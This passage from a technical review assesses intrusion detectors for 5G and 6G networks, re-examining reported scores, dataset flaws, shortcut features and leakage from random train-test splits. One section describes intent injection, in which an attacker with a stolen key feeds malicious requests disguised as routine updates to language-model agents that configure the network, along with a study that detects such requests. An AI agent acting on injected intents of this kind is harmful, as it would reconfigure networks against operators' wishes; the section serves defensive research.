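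Paolini and colleagues describe an attack as a point with a very low probability of belonging to normal traffic, but their pseudocode assigns each flow to the cloud with the largest share γ, which can give a different answer. Suppose a flow lies far from both of two clouds, with weighted densities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². Its share in the first cloud is still 99.9 per cent, because the shares must add up to 1. Its density q(h) is only about 10⁻⁹, so a detector for unfamiliar attacks should put its threshold on q(h). Using the shares would also require someone to decide which clouds represent attacks.

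The experiments used the CIC-IDS2017 dataset and two tools that overload web servers. Hulk makes every request look different so that the server cannot reuse a stored page. GoldenEye holds connections open and also requests fresh pages. The training data were 99 per cent normal traffic and 1 per cent attacks, which roughly imitates a quiet network. The team reversed the proportions for the test to represent a network under attack. They repeated each experiment five times with matrices of 10, 20 and 50 packets.

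On Hulk, the F1 scores were 97.3, 96.8 and 96.9 per cent, which average to the published figure of 97.0. On GoldenEye, which the team used only for testing, 50-packet matrices gave the best result, 92.2 per cent, and the shorter matrices came within half a point.

These high scores are hard to interpret because of the reversed proportions. Paolini and colleagues chose F1 because accuracy is misleading when one class dominates, but F1 has the same weakness when the dominant class is the one being detected. If attacks are the positive class, as is usual, a program that flagged every flow would have a precision of 99 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 99.5 per cent, which is higher than the autoencoder's.

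The false-positive rate barely affects the score. Take 10,000 test flows, of which 9,900 are attacks and 100 are harmless. With TP detected attacks and FP false alarms,

F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 9,900)

An F1 of 97.0 per cent requires a recall of 94.2 per cent if the detector flags none of the 100 harmless flows, and 95.1 per cent if it flags all of them. The detector therefore caught about 94 or 95 per cent of the Hulk attacks, but the published score is compatible with any false-positive rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The same calculation puts recall on GoldenEye at about 86 per cent. In a plot of the encoded GoldenEye test data, most normal flows lie in a dense region with few attacks nearby, so the true false-positive rate is probably well below 100 per cent. An operator would still need to know that rate, particularly because a base station usually handles mostly harmless traffic, whereas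 the test data were mostly attacks.

### Other detectors proposed for 6G

Abdelrahim's *A Novel Data Offloading with Deep Learning Enabled Cyberattack Detection Model*, a chapter in *AI-Enabled 6G Networks and Applications* (Gupta, Ragab and colleagues, 2022), has the title closest to the subject of attack detection at the 6G edge. Data offloading means sending a device's computing work to a nearby server. The publisher's public preview includes no dataset or score, only the opening of the introduction, which argues for moving AI to the network edge because phones and sensors there will generate so much data. A journal article by Gopalakrishnan, Ruby and colleagues, *Deep learning enabled data offloading with cyber attack detection model*, has almost the same title but refers to "mobile edge computing systems" and leaves out 6G. The similar titles suggest that the task is not specific to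 6G, but they do not prove that the methods are the same.

Other studies tested their detectors on much older data. *Deep Learning Based Cyber Attack Detection in 6G Wireless Networks* (Brij Gupta, Chui and colleagues, 2023) used KDD Cup 99, whose traffic dates from 1998. *Multi-scale convolutional auto encoder for anomaly detection in 6G environment* (Alsubai, Umer and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on fuzzing, in which an attacker sends random or invalid input to find flaws. It used Kitsune, a 2018 collection of nine attacks on small networks of cameras and other connected devices, according to *Enhancing security in 6G-enabled wireless sensor networks for smart cities* (Khan, Usama and colleagues, 2025).

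Khan and colleagues also used Kitsune, along with 5G-NIDD, a dataset collected from a 5G test network at the University of Oulu in Finland. They say a 6G dataset would have been ideal but none exists. In *Convolutional neural networks and mixture of experts for intrusion detection*, Ilias, Doukas and colleagues (2026) combined 5G-NIDD with NANCY, which comes from an Open RAN test network. Alattas (2025) does not mention 6G in the title of *Advancing artificial intelligence-enabled cybersecurity framework using ensemble deep representation learning*, but proposes a detector for networks that combine cloud servers, edge servers and connected devices.

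| Paper | Model | Data and reported accuracy | Mobile-network data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | Image-recognition network applied to traffic drawn as heat maps | KDD Cup 99: 94% | None |
| Mhawi and colleagues | Autoencoder followed by a classifier | CSE-CIC-IDS2018: 86% | None |
| Alsubai and colleagues | Convolutional autoencoder with filters of several sizes | Kitsune: 97.50% | None |
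| Khan and colleagues | Transformer, convolutional network and LSTM autoencoder in parallel | Kitsune: 99.83%; 5G-NIDD: 99.27% | 5G test network |
| Ilias and colleagues | Convolutional network that sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks | 5G-NIDD: 99.96%; NANCY: 79.59% | 5G test networks |
| Alattas | Three deep networks combined | Edge-IIoTset: 99.31%; TON_IoT: 99.24% | None |

The score and model given for Gupta and colleagues come from the literature survey by Khan and colleagues. That survey also describes other 6G detectors tested on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and CICDDoS2019. One of these detectors had a reported accuracy of up to 99.9 per cent.

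Very little in these tests is specific to 6G. Paolini and colleagues specify where in a mobile network their detector would run, but they designed it around a 5G base station and tested it on traffic from an ordinary computer network. The other designs would work the same way in an office network. Gupta and colleagues list Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many users, among the threats they detect, but the four attack classes in KDD Cup 99 do not include them. Alsubai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that 6G networks were increasingly being deployed, although none existed yet. Khan and colleagues use 5G-NIDD to represent sensor networks that do not run on the internet protocol, but all the floods and scans in that dataset use it.

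The percentages also cannot be used to rank the models, because the datasets differ in difficulty. Ilias and colleagues' model was 20 percentage points less accurate on NANCY than on 5G-NIDD, even after they removed NANCY's two rarest attack types.

The way Ilias and colleagues prepared the data may explain part of the gap. Some 5G-NIDD records have missing values, and they replaced each missing number with the average for that record's class. If the average is 0.9 for floods and 0.2 for harmless traffic, a flood with a missing value receives 0.9 and a harmless flow receives 0.2, so the filled-in value reveals the class. This method would be impossible on a live network, where the detector has to work out the class itself. NANCY has no missing values, so the detector could not benefit from this there. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, and only a new run with a different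 filling method could show how much of the 99.96 per cent depends on this one.

Near 100 per cent accuracy, differences between models become very small. Alattas presents the combined network as superior, but the paper's literature table lists an earlier method at 99.37 per cent on the same two datasets. The 0.06-point gap between that figure and Alattas's better result amounts to six flows in a test of 10,000, and a different random split could easily reverse it.

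The 86 per cent reported by Mhawi and colleagues is the lowest headline figure here, and the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. Their system uses an autoencoder to compress 100 input numbers into 50, then trains a classifier on those 50 using labelled traffic, so it depends on labelled attacks even though they emphasise learning without labels. They compare it with six other classifiers, and one table gives all seven the same accuracy, 84.2 per cent for two classes and 81.3 per cent for several. In another table, the autoencoder has the same precision and recall on SQL injection, with 53 records, as on denial of service, with 1.3 million. A third lists its false-positive rates as 86 to 88 per cent. A detector that flagged 86 per cent of the harmless traffic could be at most about 46 per cent accurate on this mix of traffic, so those rows are presumably mislabelled.

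Mhawi and colleagues also claim to improve on earlier systems, but they cite a hybrid network with 97.75 per cent accuracy on the same dataset. The experiment needs to be repeated before the 86 per cent figure is used to compare detectors.

Alsubai and colleagues report a precision of 94.81 per cent, a recall of 94.50 per cent and an F1 of 93.50 per cent, which is lower than both. For a single class, F1 always lies between precision and recall, so it should be about 94.65 per cent here. An F1 averaged over several classes can fall below both the average precision and the average recall, which may explain the reported score.

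### What deeper models gain

In April 2026, Hussain and colleagues searched five databases for a literature review. They ran five searches in each, covering general 5G and 6G security, edge security, detection from call records, shared training across sites, and language models and network simulations. The searches returned about 134,000 results, more than three quarters of them from Google Scholar and many of them duplicates. To be included, a study had to address mobile network security or use a learning method that could be applied directly to call records or radio measurements. The team removed duplicates, then screened titles, abstracts and full texts, which left 128 studies. A second author checked a tenth of the abstract decisions. The team describes all 128 studies as peer-reviewed, although its rules also allowed preprints with more than five citations or active follow-up.

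The best-known accuracy finding in Hussain and colleagues' review of 128 studies is that deeper feed-forward and convolutional networks gain roughly one to three percentage points over shallow models with the same features, but take three to ten times as long per decision. They cite a single source for this finding, not an average over the 128 studies. They also estimate that the most interpretable methods, such as decision trees, are 5 to 15 points less accurate, so the size of the gain evidently depends on the choice of simple method for comparison.

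Even a small gain in accuracy could matter, since going from 97 to 99 per cent removes two thirds of the errors. If half of the test flows were harmless and the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, the false-positive rate would fall by four percentage points, or about 40,000 false alarms per million harmless flows. If the improvement came entirely from catching more attacks, the false-positive rate would not change. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases, and Hussain and colleagues list properly calibrated false-positive rates among the measurements that researchers report too rarely.

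The review also concludes that better features have improved accuracy more than better neural network designs have. That fits the LUCID experiment, where a model with a million parameters did no better than one with 2,241 on the same packet data. An operator with a limited budget therefore has reason to spend on collecting better measurements before buying a larger model.

Hussain and colleagues find that accuracy on public benchmarks now often exceeds 97 per cent, compared with 91 to 98 per cent on operators' call records. They attribute the difference to the benchmarks. This is plausible, but the detection tasks also differ, since call records reveal unusual activity in a cell and the benchmarks mostly contain floods and intrusions. Individual figures in the review also need checking, because it lists 99 per cent for LUCID on CICDDoS2019, a dataset that Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues did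 not use when they tested LUCID.

### What a random split can measure

A random split can measure accuracy precisely, but only on traffic from the same source as the training data. LUCID's combined test set had 22,416 samples, enough to estimate its accuracy of 99.46 per cent to within about a tenth of a point if the samples are independent. The test estimates ε_S(h), the error on the old network, in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. It can't estimate the other two terms, d and λ, because it includes no traffic from a second network.

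A high score on a single dataset shows that the recorded features are enough to separate the dataset's attacks from its harmless traffic. It does not show whether those features reflect what the attacks do or only how the researchers generated them. A low score can be more informative, because a detector that performs poorly on traffic from the network where its training data was collected is unlikely to do better on another network.

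Paolini and colleagues also found that a classifier that detects one attack well can do much worse on another. They trained an ordinary classifier, with the same structure as their autoencoder's encoder, on labelled Hulk traffic. Its F1 on Hulk was 96.7 per cent, about the same as the autoencoder's. On traffic from GoldenEye, another tool for overloading web servers, recorded on the same test network, its F1 was 54.46 per cent. If the test again consisted of 99 per cent attacks, the classifier missed more than 60 per cent of them. The autoencoder missed only about 14 per cent, but without the two false-positive rates it is impossible to tell how much of that advantage came from flagging more traffic.

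## Datasets captured on 5G and Open RAN test networks

Khan et al. and Ilias et al. both tested their detectors on 5G-NIDD, a dataset captured on a 5G test network in Oulu. Traffic from such networks is the closest available substitute for that of a 6G edge server. It passes through real base stations and radio links, unlike the traffic in the older public datasets, but researchers choose the attacks and run them at planned times.

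Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2022) say in *5G-NIDD* that they built the dataset because operators rarely share live traffic, which could compromise customers' privacy and reveal weaknesses in the network. They also knew of no earlier dataset made from the flows of a real 5G network. *Descriptor*, by Siriwardhana, Samarakoon and colleagues, is a later peer-reviewed description of the dataset.

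### How the Oulu team recorded 5G-NIDD

The team used two small indoor base stations and connected a group of phones and one attacker to each. Each attacker was a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) that reached its base station through Wi-Fi and a 5G modem. The attackers targeted a server at the edge of the network. The phones streamed live video, browsed the web, logged in to remote machines and transferred files, so the harmless traffic came from real devices rather than a traffic generator.

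5G-NIDD was captured on a non-standalone network, which combined 5G radio with a 4G core, so the dataset contains no traffic from a 5G core.

The team recorded on two working days, 26 and 29 August 2022. Each session for a flood or slow-rate attack lasted 30 minutes. One attacker started after five minutes and the other after ten, and each ran for ten minutes, so their attacks overlapped for five. Two of the three port scans had ten-minute sessions. The published timetable lists the third, the UDP scan, in the same half hour as the ICMP flood. Either the timetable contains a mistake or the two attacks ran at once, in which case the labels for that period are worth checking.

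Samarakoon and colleagues report eight hours of traffic in total. The sessions in the timetable add up to 3 hours and 50 minutes, so they presumably counted the two base stations separately.

| Traffic | What happens | Tool | Flows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | Phones stream, browse, log in and transfer files | None | 477,737 |
| UDP flood | Attacker sends packets that need no connection | Hping3 | 457,340 |
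| HTTP flood | Attacker sends masses of web requests | GoldenEye | 140,812 |
| Slow-rate attack | Attacker holds web connections open | Slowloris, Torshammer | 73,124 |
| TCP connect scan | Attacker completes a connection to each port | Nmap | 20,052 |
| SYN scan | Attacker begins a connection to each port | Nmap | 20,043 |
| UDP scan | Attacker sends each port a UDP packet | Nmap | 15,906 |
| SYN flood | Attacker leaves connections half open | Hping3 | 9,721 |
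| ICMP flood | Attacker sends masses of "ping" messages | Hping3 | 1,155 |

Samarakoon and colleagues count nine attack types, but in their own tests they combined the two slow-rate tools, which left eight attack types plus harmless traffic. The dataset also labels each attack flow with the tool that produced it, so other researchers can train a classifier to tell the two slow-rate tools apart. *Critical Analysis of 5G Networks Traffic Intrusion using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP* (2023) reports that attacks make up 61 per cent of the 1,215,890 flows and that the UDP flood makes up 62 per cent of the attacks.

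The number of flow records does not reliably indicate the size of an attack. In 5G-NIDD, the UDP flood produced about 400 times as many records as the ICMP flood, although each lasted ten minutes per attacker. One likely reason is that monitoring software groups packets partly by port number, and ICMP messages have no ports, so thousands of them can end up in one record. A detector's overall accuracy on the dataset therefore depends heavily on how well it classifies the UDP flood and hardly at all on how well it classifies the ICMP flood.

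### From tunnelled packets to model scores

A base station adds extra headers to each user packet and sends it through a tunnel to the core network. The Oulu team recorded packets with these headers, then removed the headers before calculating features. The resulting flow records have the same format as records from an office network. A detector trained on them gets no information about the tunnel, such as its identifier. The team also published the original packets, which still include the headers.

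A program called Argus then converted the packets into flows with 112 features each. The team removed features that were empty or constant, along with addresses and ports, which would have identified the attackers directly. When two features had a correlation above 0.90, they dropped one. They ranked the rest by the ANOVA F-score,

F = variance between classes / variance within classes

which is high if a feature's average differs greatly between attacks and harmless traffic and its values vary little within each class.

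The team trained five models on 70 per cent of the flows and tested them on the other 30 per cent, using the ten highest-ranked features. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. The neural network was a small feed-forward network with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. All figures in the table except the missed attacks are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, attack or harmless | False-positive rate | Missed attacks, of about 221,000 | Accuracy, nine classes |
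| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 99.95 | 0.06 | 114 | 99.48 |
| Decision tree | 99.90 | 0.19 | 109 | 99.17 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.87 | 0.24 | 134 | 99.48 |
| Neural network | 99.85 | 0.20 | 255 | 99.50 |
| Naive Bayes | 96.35 | 5.28 | 5,751 | 40.99 |

The false-positive rates and missed attacks come from the paper's confusion matrices, whose row and column labels must have been swapped, because the matrices match the reported recall only when the labels are reversed. With the labels corrected, the decision tree missed the fewest attacks and the random forest raised the fewest false alarms, the reverse of what the team concluded. The random forest's nine-class score is also doubtful, since its confusion matrix implies an accuracy of about 90 per cent.

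On 5G-NIDD, the neural network took 150 seconds to train and the decision tree about four, yet the tree was slightly more accurate at separating attacks from harmless traffic, at 99.90 per cent. That leaves a deeper network almost no room to improve, so the dataset is a weak test of whether deep learning is worth the extra computation.

These false-positive rates are low for the field, but if one flow in 10,000 were an attack, only about 15 per cent of the random forest's alarms and about 5 per cent of the neural network's would be real.

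Most of the remaining errors involved similar kinds of traffic. The models confused HTTP floods with slow-rate attacks, which both target web servers. The neural network also labelled about 6 per cent of UDP scan flows as harmless.

### Features that may reveal the experiment

The three highest-ranked features for separating attacks from harmless traffic were "Seq", "Offset" and "sTtl". The names suggest properties of the packets, but two of the three appear to describe the recording. According to OpenArgus' *RA(1)*, the manual for the program that prints Argus records, the fields contain the following:

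- **Seq** is the Argus sequence number, a number that the monitoring software gives to a record.
- **Offset** is the record's position in the file or stream, in bytes.
- **sTtl** is the time-to-live value of packets from the source. This is a counter in each packet that every router on the way lowers by one.

A model could use Seq and Offset as shortcuts, because the team converted each session's recording separately and the attacks always ran in the same part of the session. Suppose a file begins with 3,000 harmless flows from the first five minutes. The flood then adds 200,000 attack flows, mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and the rest of the file is harmless. A rule that flags every record numbered from 3,001 to 209,000 would catch the whole flood, and 97 per cent of its alarms would be correct. This rule would be useless on a live network, where a record's number depends mainly on when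 someone started the monitoring software.

The time-to-live value could reflect the layout of the test network, because the attackers' packets passed through a separate modem and the phones' packets did not. If the modem lowered the value, as routers do, attack packets would have reached the base station with a lower value than phone packets that started with the same one. A hijacked phone on a real network would not differ from other phones in this way. A related feature, "sHops", which estimates how many routers a packet has passed, ranks third for nine classes.

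Seq's F-score in the ranking, about 329,600, gives some idea of how strong the effect is. For two classes and N flows, the squared correlation between a feature and the label is F/(F + N − 2). If the team calculated the score over all 1,215,890 flows, Seq's correlation with the label is about 0.46, which is high for a number that contains no information about the traffic. A decision tree could predict the label from Seq better than the correlation suggests, because it can split Seq's range into many intervals.

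Later work confirms that models use these features. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, trained a decision-tree ensemble on 5G-NIDD and applied two methods that identify which features led to an alarm. Both methods ranked Seq, Offset, sTtl and "Start", the time at which the flow began, among the most important features. Because the attacks followed a timetable, the start time can reveal the label directly.

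Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani did not treat this as a flaw. They found the dataset's documentation incomplete and had to work out what the features meant. They describe Offset as the fragmentation offset in a packet's header, which conflicts with the Argus manual. The claim that these features are shortcuts is therefore an inference from the manual and the timetable. It is complicated by the fact that Seq and Offset both remained after features with a correlation above 0.90 were removed, so they cannot be two simple measures of the same position.

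The models might well still score highly without Seq, Offset, Start and the two distance features, because other features in the top ten have a plausible connection to attacks, such as the protocol, the flag that rejects a connection and the time a device takes to complete one. Retraining the models without those five would test this with little effort. Until someone does so, an accuracy above 99 per cent on 5G-NIDD is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on another 5G network.

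### Open RAN datasets with radio measurements

An edge server could combine packets with radio measurements, but 5G-NIDD has only packets and flows. In *Netslab-5GORAN-IDD*, Abed Zadeh, Civciss and colleagues (2025) released a dataset of network traffic, radio measurements and device measurements, recorded on a physical Open RAN test network at University College Dublin. They ran harmless traffic and denial-of-service attacks against the edge server from single and multiple sources. NetsLab, the group behind the dataset, doesn't give the number of records in its public description.

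With both flow records and radio measurements, a researcher can train detectors on each kind of data alone and on the two together, then compare them on the same attacks. Radio measurements could also give an earlier warning, because a flooding device needs a lot of radio capacity, which the base station has to allocate long before the monitoring software completes a flow record.

Xavier, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2024), in *Performance measurement dataset for open RAN with user mobility and security threats*, focused on radio measurements from OpenIreland, another Open RAN test network. They covered four harmless uses: web browsing, internet calls, video streaming and connected devices. They generated the attacks with the public tools DDoS Ripper, Hulk and Slowloris.

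The OpenIreland data also include static, pedestrian, car, bus and train scenarios, according to *RAN Performance measurements for security threats* (Xavier, 2024). Signal quality and data rates change rapidly for a phone on a train, and a detector trained only on stationary phones could mistake these changes for an attack.

The NANCY dataset, on which Ilias and colleagues' model reached only 79.59 per cent, comes from a European research project of the same name. It represents a network in which a smaller "micro-operator" extends the main operator's coverage, according to the project's *NANCY SNS JU Project*. The micro-operator can also offer its own services, including AI-based attack detection. The project attacked services running in this network and published the packets and flow records.

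The NANCY team labelled the flows by hand, using the timeline of the attacks. If the labels depend on time alone, harmless flows that occur during an attack are wrongly labelled as malicious. If a tenth of the flows during an attack were harmless, a perfect detector would appear to miss a tenth of the attack. Wrong labels might therefore explain part of the low score on NANCY, although nobody has shown that they do. An audit could compare the labels with the attackers' addresses in the packet file.

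### Attacks on signalling

The datasets above mostly contain attacks that send ordinary internet traffic to a server. A few others cover signalling, which partly fills the gap that Hussain and colleagues found in the older public datasets.

NetsLab's *RRC Signalling Storm Dataset* contains signalling storms from a physical Open RAN test network. The group recorded both network flows and data from the lowest layers of the radio system, aiming to detect storms sooner.

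The *5GC PFCP Intrusion Detection Dataset* covers attacks inside a 5G core. PFCP is the protocol that the core's session manager uses to control the equipment that forwards user data. The attacker is an insider who already controls part of the core. In one attack, the attacker sends the forwarding equipment false instructions to discard a device's packets. The device stays connected to the network but can no longer exchange data, so a detector that monitors user traffic would register only that the traffic had stopped, not why.

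Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani used this dataset together with a third, MSA, which has 21 types of attack on 4G and 5G signalling. Some track a phone's location, drain its battery or force it onto a less capable service.

Both datasets are small. The PFCP data have 7,199 flows, and MSA has 25,160 samples, of which only 905 are harmless. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's test set contained 186 of the harmless samples. A detector that raised no false alarms on 186 independent harmless samples could still have a false-positive rate as high as 1.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, an evaluator would need about 30,000 harmless samples with no false alarms.

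### Intent injection, a threat to AI-run networks

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs published *On Identifying Adversarial Intent Injection in AI-Native 6G Networks*, a study of an attack they associate with 6G. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI decision-making in network control, lists the study's title. Markovic (2026) describes the data and results in *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*.

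An intent is a request that states a desired outcome, such as a short delay for a factory's cameras, and leaves software to work out the settings. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes how a request could travel through such a system:

operator's dashboard → API gateway → intent manager → policy configurator → network controller

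The gateway accepts requests from other software. The intent manager puts each request into a structured form, and the policy configurator turns it into rules for the controller. Both could be AI agents based on language models. An attacker with a stolen access key could submit malicious requests that look like routine updates. This attack doesn't require a flood of traffic or unusual packets, so the detectors described so far would miss it.

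The Ottawa and Nokia team had no recorded attacks of this kind, so they wrote 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They created the malicious intents by writing 20 basic requests, including attempts to steal data, and making nine variants of each. They then relabeled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign intents as malicious to represent ambiguous cases.

The team also tested whether obvious words were enough to identify the attacks, but a simple filter with 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10 per cent of the malicious intents. The attacks could still share subtler patterns, because they all derive from the same 20 requests. A fair test of how well a model detects new attacks would have to keep all variants of a request together, in either the training data or the test data.

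The study's main idea is that the timing of an attacker's requests may help reveal the attack. The team arranged requests in four patterns, with malicious ones arriving at a steady average rate, at random, increasingly often, or less and less often. Their detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests and flagged for human review those likely to contain a malicious one. A detector trained on labelled examples caught between three quarters and 96 per cent of the malicious runs, depending on the pattern. Another, trained only on normal requests, caught the most in three of the four patterns but missed about a third of the malicious runs at the steady rate. An earlier detector that judged each request separately caught between half and 60 per cent of malicious cases.

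The comparison probably makes the new detectors look better than they are, because finding a run that contains an attack is easier than finding the attack itself. If 200 of the 1,100 intents were malicious and arrived at random, the chance that a run of six contained at least one would be 1 − (900/1,100)⁶, or about 70 per cent. A detector that flagged every run would then catch every attack, and about 70 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The detection rates therefore mean little without the false-positive rates, which Markovic does not give. The researchers also chose the timing patterns themselves, and real attackers may behave differently.

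### What the test networks leave out

Nobody can yet record authentic 6G signalling, because 3GPP has not finished specifying it. Better 5G data could fill several other gaps sooner.

The right response to an attack depends partly on which network slice a flow belongs to. 5G-NIDD cannot provide this information because the 5G core manages slices, and the Oulu network where the dataset was captured had a 4G core. NetsLab does not mention slices in its description of its Open RAN dataset.

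The recordings also cover few places. Samarakoon and colleagues published separate files for their two base stations so that researchers could study training a shared model across sites. But the two stations were the same model, served the same kinds of phone and faced the same attacks five minutes apart. A real operator's sites, such as a motorway and a hospital, differ much more.

Another weakness of 5G-NIDD is its short duration. It has enough harmless flows to measure a false-positive rate of 0.06 per cent fairly precisely, but they all come from two working days, between about 10:30 am and 4:30 pm, with no night or weekend traffic. The recording was also too short to show how well a detector would work after months of software updates and new devices. Operators' call records can cover longer periods and more cells but contain much less detail about each connection.

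The attacks in 5G-NIDD were also an easy test for a detector. The attackers ran well-known public tools for ten minutes at a time and did not react to being detected, because no detector was running. Samarakoon and colleagues propose attacks that adapt to the detector as future work. They also suggest labelling attacks by their harm to other users' service as well as by when the tools ran, which would let an operator measure whether a detector catches the most harmful attacks.

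## Re-analyses of public datasets and of how models are tested

Most of the scores reported so far come from random splits of a single dataset. Several researchers have since re-examined the popular datasets by checking packets and labels by hand or repeating the tests under stricter rules. They found that many test flows were near copies of training flows and that many records were wrong.

### How a random split leaks

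Data leakage means that the test data contain information that was, in effect, already available in training. Suppose an attacker runs a password-guessing tool against a server. The tool makes 5,000 guesses, and for each one it opens a connection, exchanges about a dozen packets and disconnects. This produces 5,000 flow records that differ by a few bytes or milliseconds. A random 70/30 split puts about 3,500 in the training set and 1,500 in the test set. A model can then label the test flows correctly by memorizing the training flows, without learning anything about password guessing that would help with a different tool or server.

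Shuffling the data more thoroughly does not keep near-identical copies of test flows out of the training set. If a test flow has ten such copies and 70% of the data is randomly assigned to training, the chance that none of them lands in the training set is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

Real datasets can be just as repetitive. Flood's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (2025), which includes a 2024 study with Gints Engelen, David Aspinall and others, examines the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017. All of them targeted the Apache web server's default page. Excluding records that the software had split incorrectly, the server's reply was within 1 per cent of 11,595 bytes in 97 per cent of the attack flows. No harmless flow had a reply of that size.

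The remedy is to hold out whole attack runs. An evaluator trains the model on all runs but one, tests it on the remaining run, and repeats this until every run has been used for testing. The 5,000 password guesses are then either all in the training set or all in the test set.

### Random splits against held-out runs

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, compared the two kinds of test on UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Few public datasets mark where one attack run ends and the next begins, so Campos often used the day of recording as a substitute.

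The main models were random forests and XGBoost, which both combine decision trees and are not deep networks. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, while XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

A random forest and a single decision tree both reached an F1 of 0.997 at separating attacks from harmless traffic on a random 70/30 split of CIC-IDS2017, matching the near-perfect scores in earlier papers. The best F1 was only 0.596 when whole runs were held out for testing. The table gives the best result for each of the three New Brunswick traffic datasets.

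| Dataset, runs held out | Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |

Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.997 to 0.596. The two scores come from different models with different settings, although the random forest's own score also fell a long way, to 0.519 at best. The stricter test is also harder than recognising a second run of a tool in the training data. CIC-IDS2017 has five denial-of-service runs, each with a different tool, so a model tested on one of them has not been trained on that tool's traffic. Campos regards this as a conservative test of whether a model can recognise a type of attack, which an operator would also want to know.

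The port scan probably accounts for much of the loss. Campos merged it with the dataset's "infiltration" attack, in which an intruder works from a compromised machine inside the network. The scan has about 159,000 flows and the infiltration only 36, so a model tested on the scan had 36 related examples to learn from. The classifier that named attack types recognised none of the merged class. If the binary model also missed the scan, those flows would make up more than half of the attack flows it missed.

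Identifying the type of attack was much harder than detecting one. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on each class) of 99.3 per cent for two classes but 38.2 per cent for ten. It often labelled denial-of-service flows as "exploits". Campos also trained a separate model for each attack type. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this raised recall on distributed floods from 0.2 to 68.4 per cent, but only half of the flood model's alarms were correct.

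Nobody has repeated the full comparison with deep networks, but they can memorise repeated flows at least as easily as trees can, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid this problem. In Campos's tests, XGBoost did best with its shallowest trees on all three datasets in the table, which suggests that extra capacity mostly went into memorising. The convolutional classifier that Paolini and colleagues trained on Hulk did far worse on GoldenEye, which also suggests that deep networks have this problem.

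### What was wrong with CIC-IDS2017

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traced the records of CIC-IDS2017 back to the original packets and found errors at almost every stage.

The most common error was in how CICFlowMeter, the program that produced the flow records, handled the end of a TCP connection. A connection closes normally once both sides have sent a packet with the FIN flag, but CICFlowMeter closed the record at the first FIN. The last few packets, usually two, became a separate record with the same label as the original. These leftover records made up 25.9 per cent of the dataset. They sometimes also caused the program to swap the source and destination of the next flow, so an attack could be labelled harmless.

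The labels were also weak because the New Brunswick team had marked flows as attacks by their addresses and times, without checking their contents. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. Of the 652 flows labelled as cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious script in a web page, only 27 were left after Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and set the empty ones aside. The botnet's controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines, but the rejected connections were still labelled as botnet traffic. Engelen and colleagues relabelled flows without attacker data as "attempted".

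They could not repair one fault in the Hulk attack itself. Hulk is supposed to make a server hold connections open, but the version used in the dataset sent instructions to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Hulk has more flows than any other attack in CIC-IDS2017, and Paolini and colleagues used it for their main test. Their F1 of 97 per cent therefore measures how well a detector recognises an ineffective version of the attack.

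In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and reported many further errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both datasets. They also published corrected labels and the code that assigns them. In their instructions for rebuilding the data, *CNS2022 Code*, they tell users to delete a packet file from the 2018 dataset because it repeats traffic from the previous day. If the data are split at random, such duplicates can put exact copies of training examples in the test set.

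Other teams reached similar conclusions about CIC-IDS2017. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances*, showed that the dataset's errors change the measured performance of detectors. *Network Intrusion Detection* rebuilt the flows with its own software, and scores improved for every algorithm it tested.

### Faulty data or weak models

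A low score on held-out runs could come from weak models or faulty data. Campos ran the same models and type of test on the original dataset and on the corrected version that Liu and colleagues produced, which helps separate the two causes. The best F1 was 0.596 on the original data and 0.949 on the corrected data. Across the eight combinations of model and tree depth tried on each version, the lowest score on the corrected data was 0.797, well above the best on the original. Faulty records therefore explain a large part of the low score.

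The two versions are not fully comparable. The corrected version keeps only successful attacks, whereas a live detector must also handle failed ones. Its merged scan and infiltration class also has three runs instead of two and about 72,000 more flows, so a model tested on one scan can learn from many more related examples. The extra flows presumably come from attacks that the original labels missed, in which case the gain still comes from repairing the data.

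None of this would have shown up with a random split. Engelen and colleagues used a random 75/25 split to test a random forest on the original flows and on their corrected flows, and its average F1 was 0.99 on both.

| F1 on CIC-IDS2017 | Original | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split (Engelen and colleagues, average over all classes) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Runs held out (Campos, attack or harmless) | 0.596 | 0.949 |

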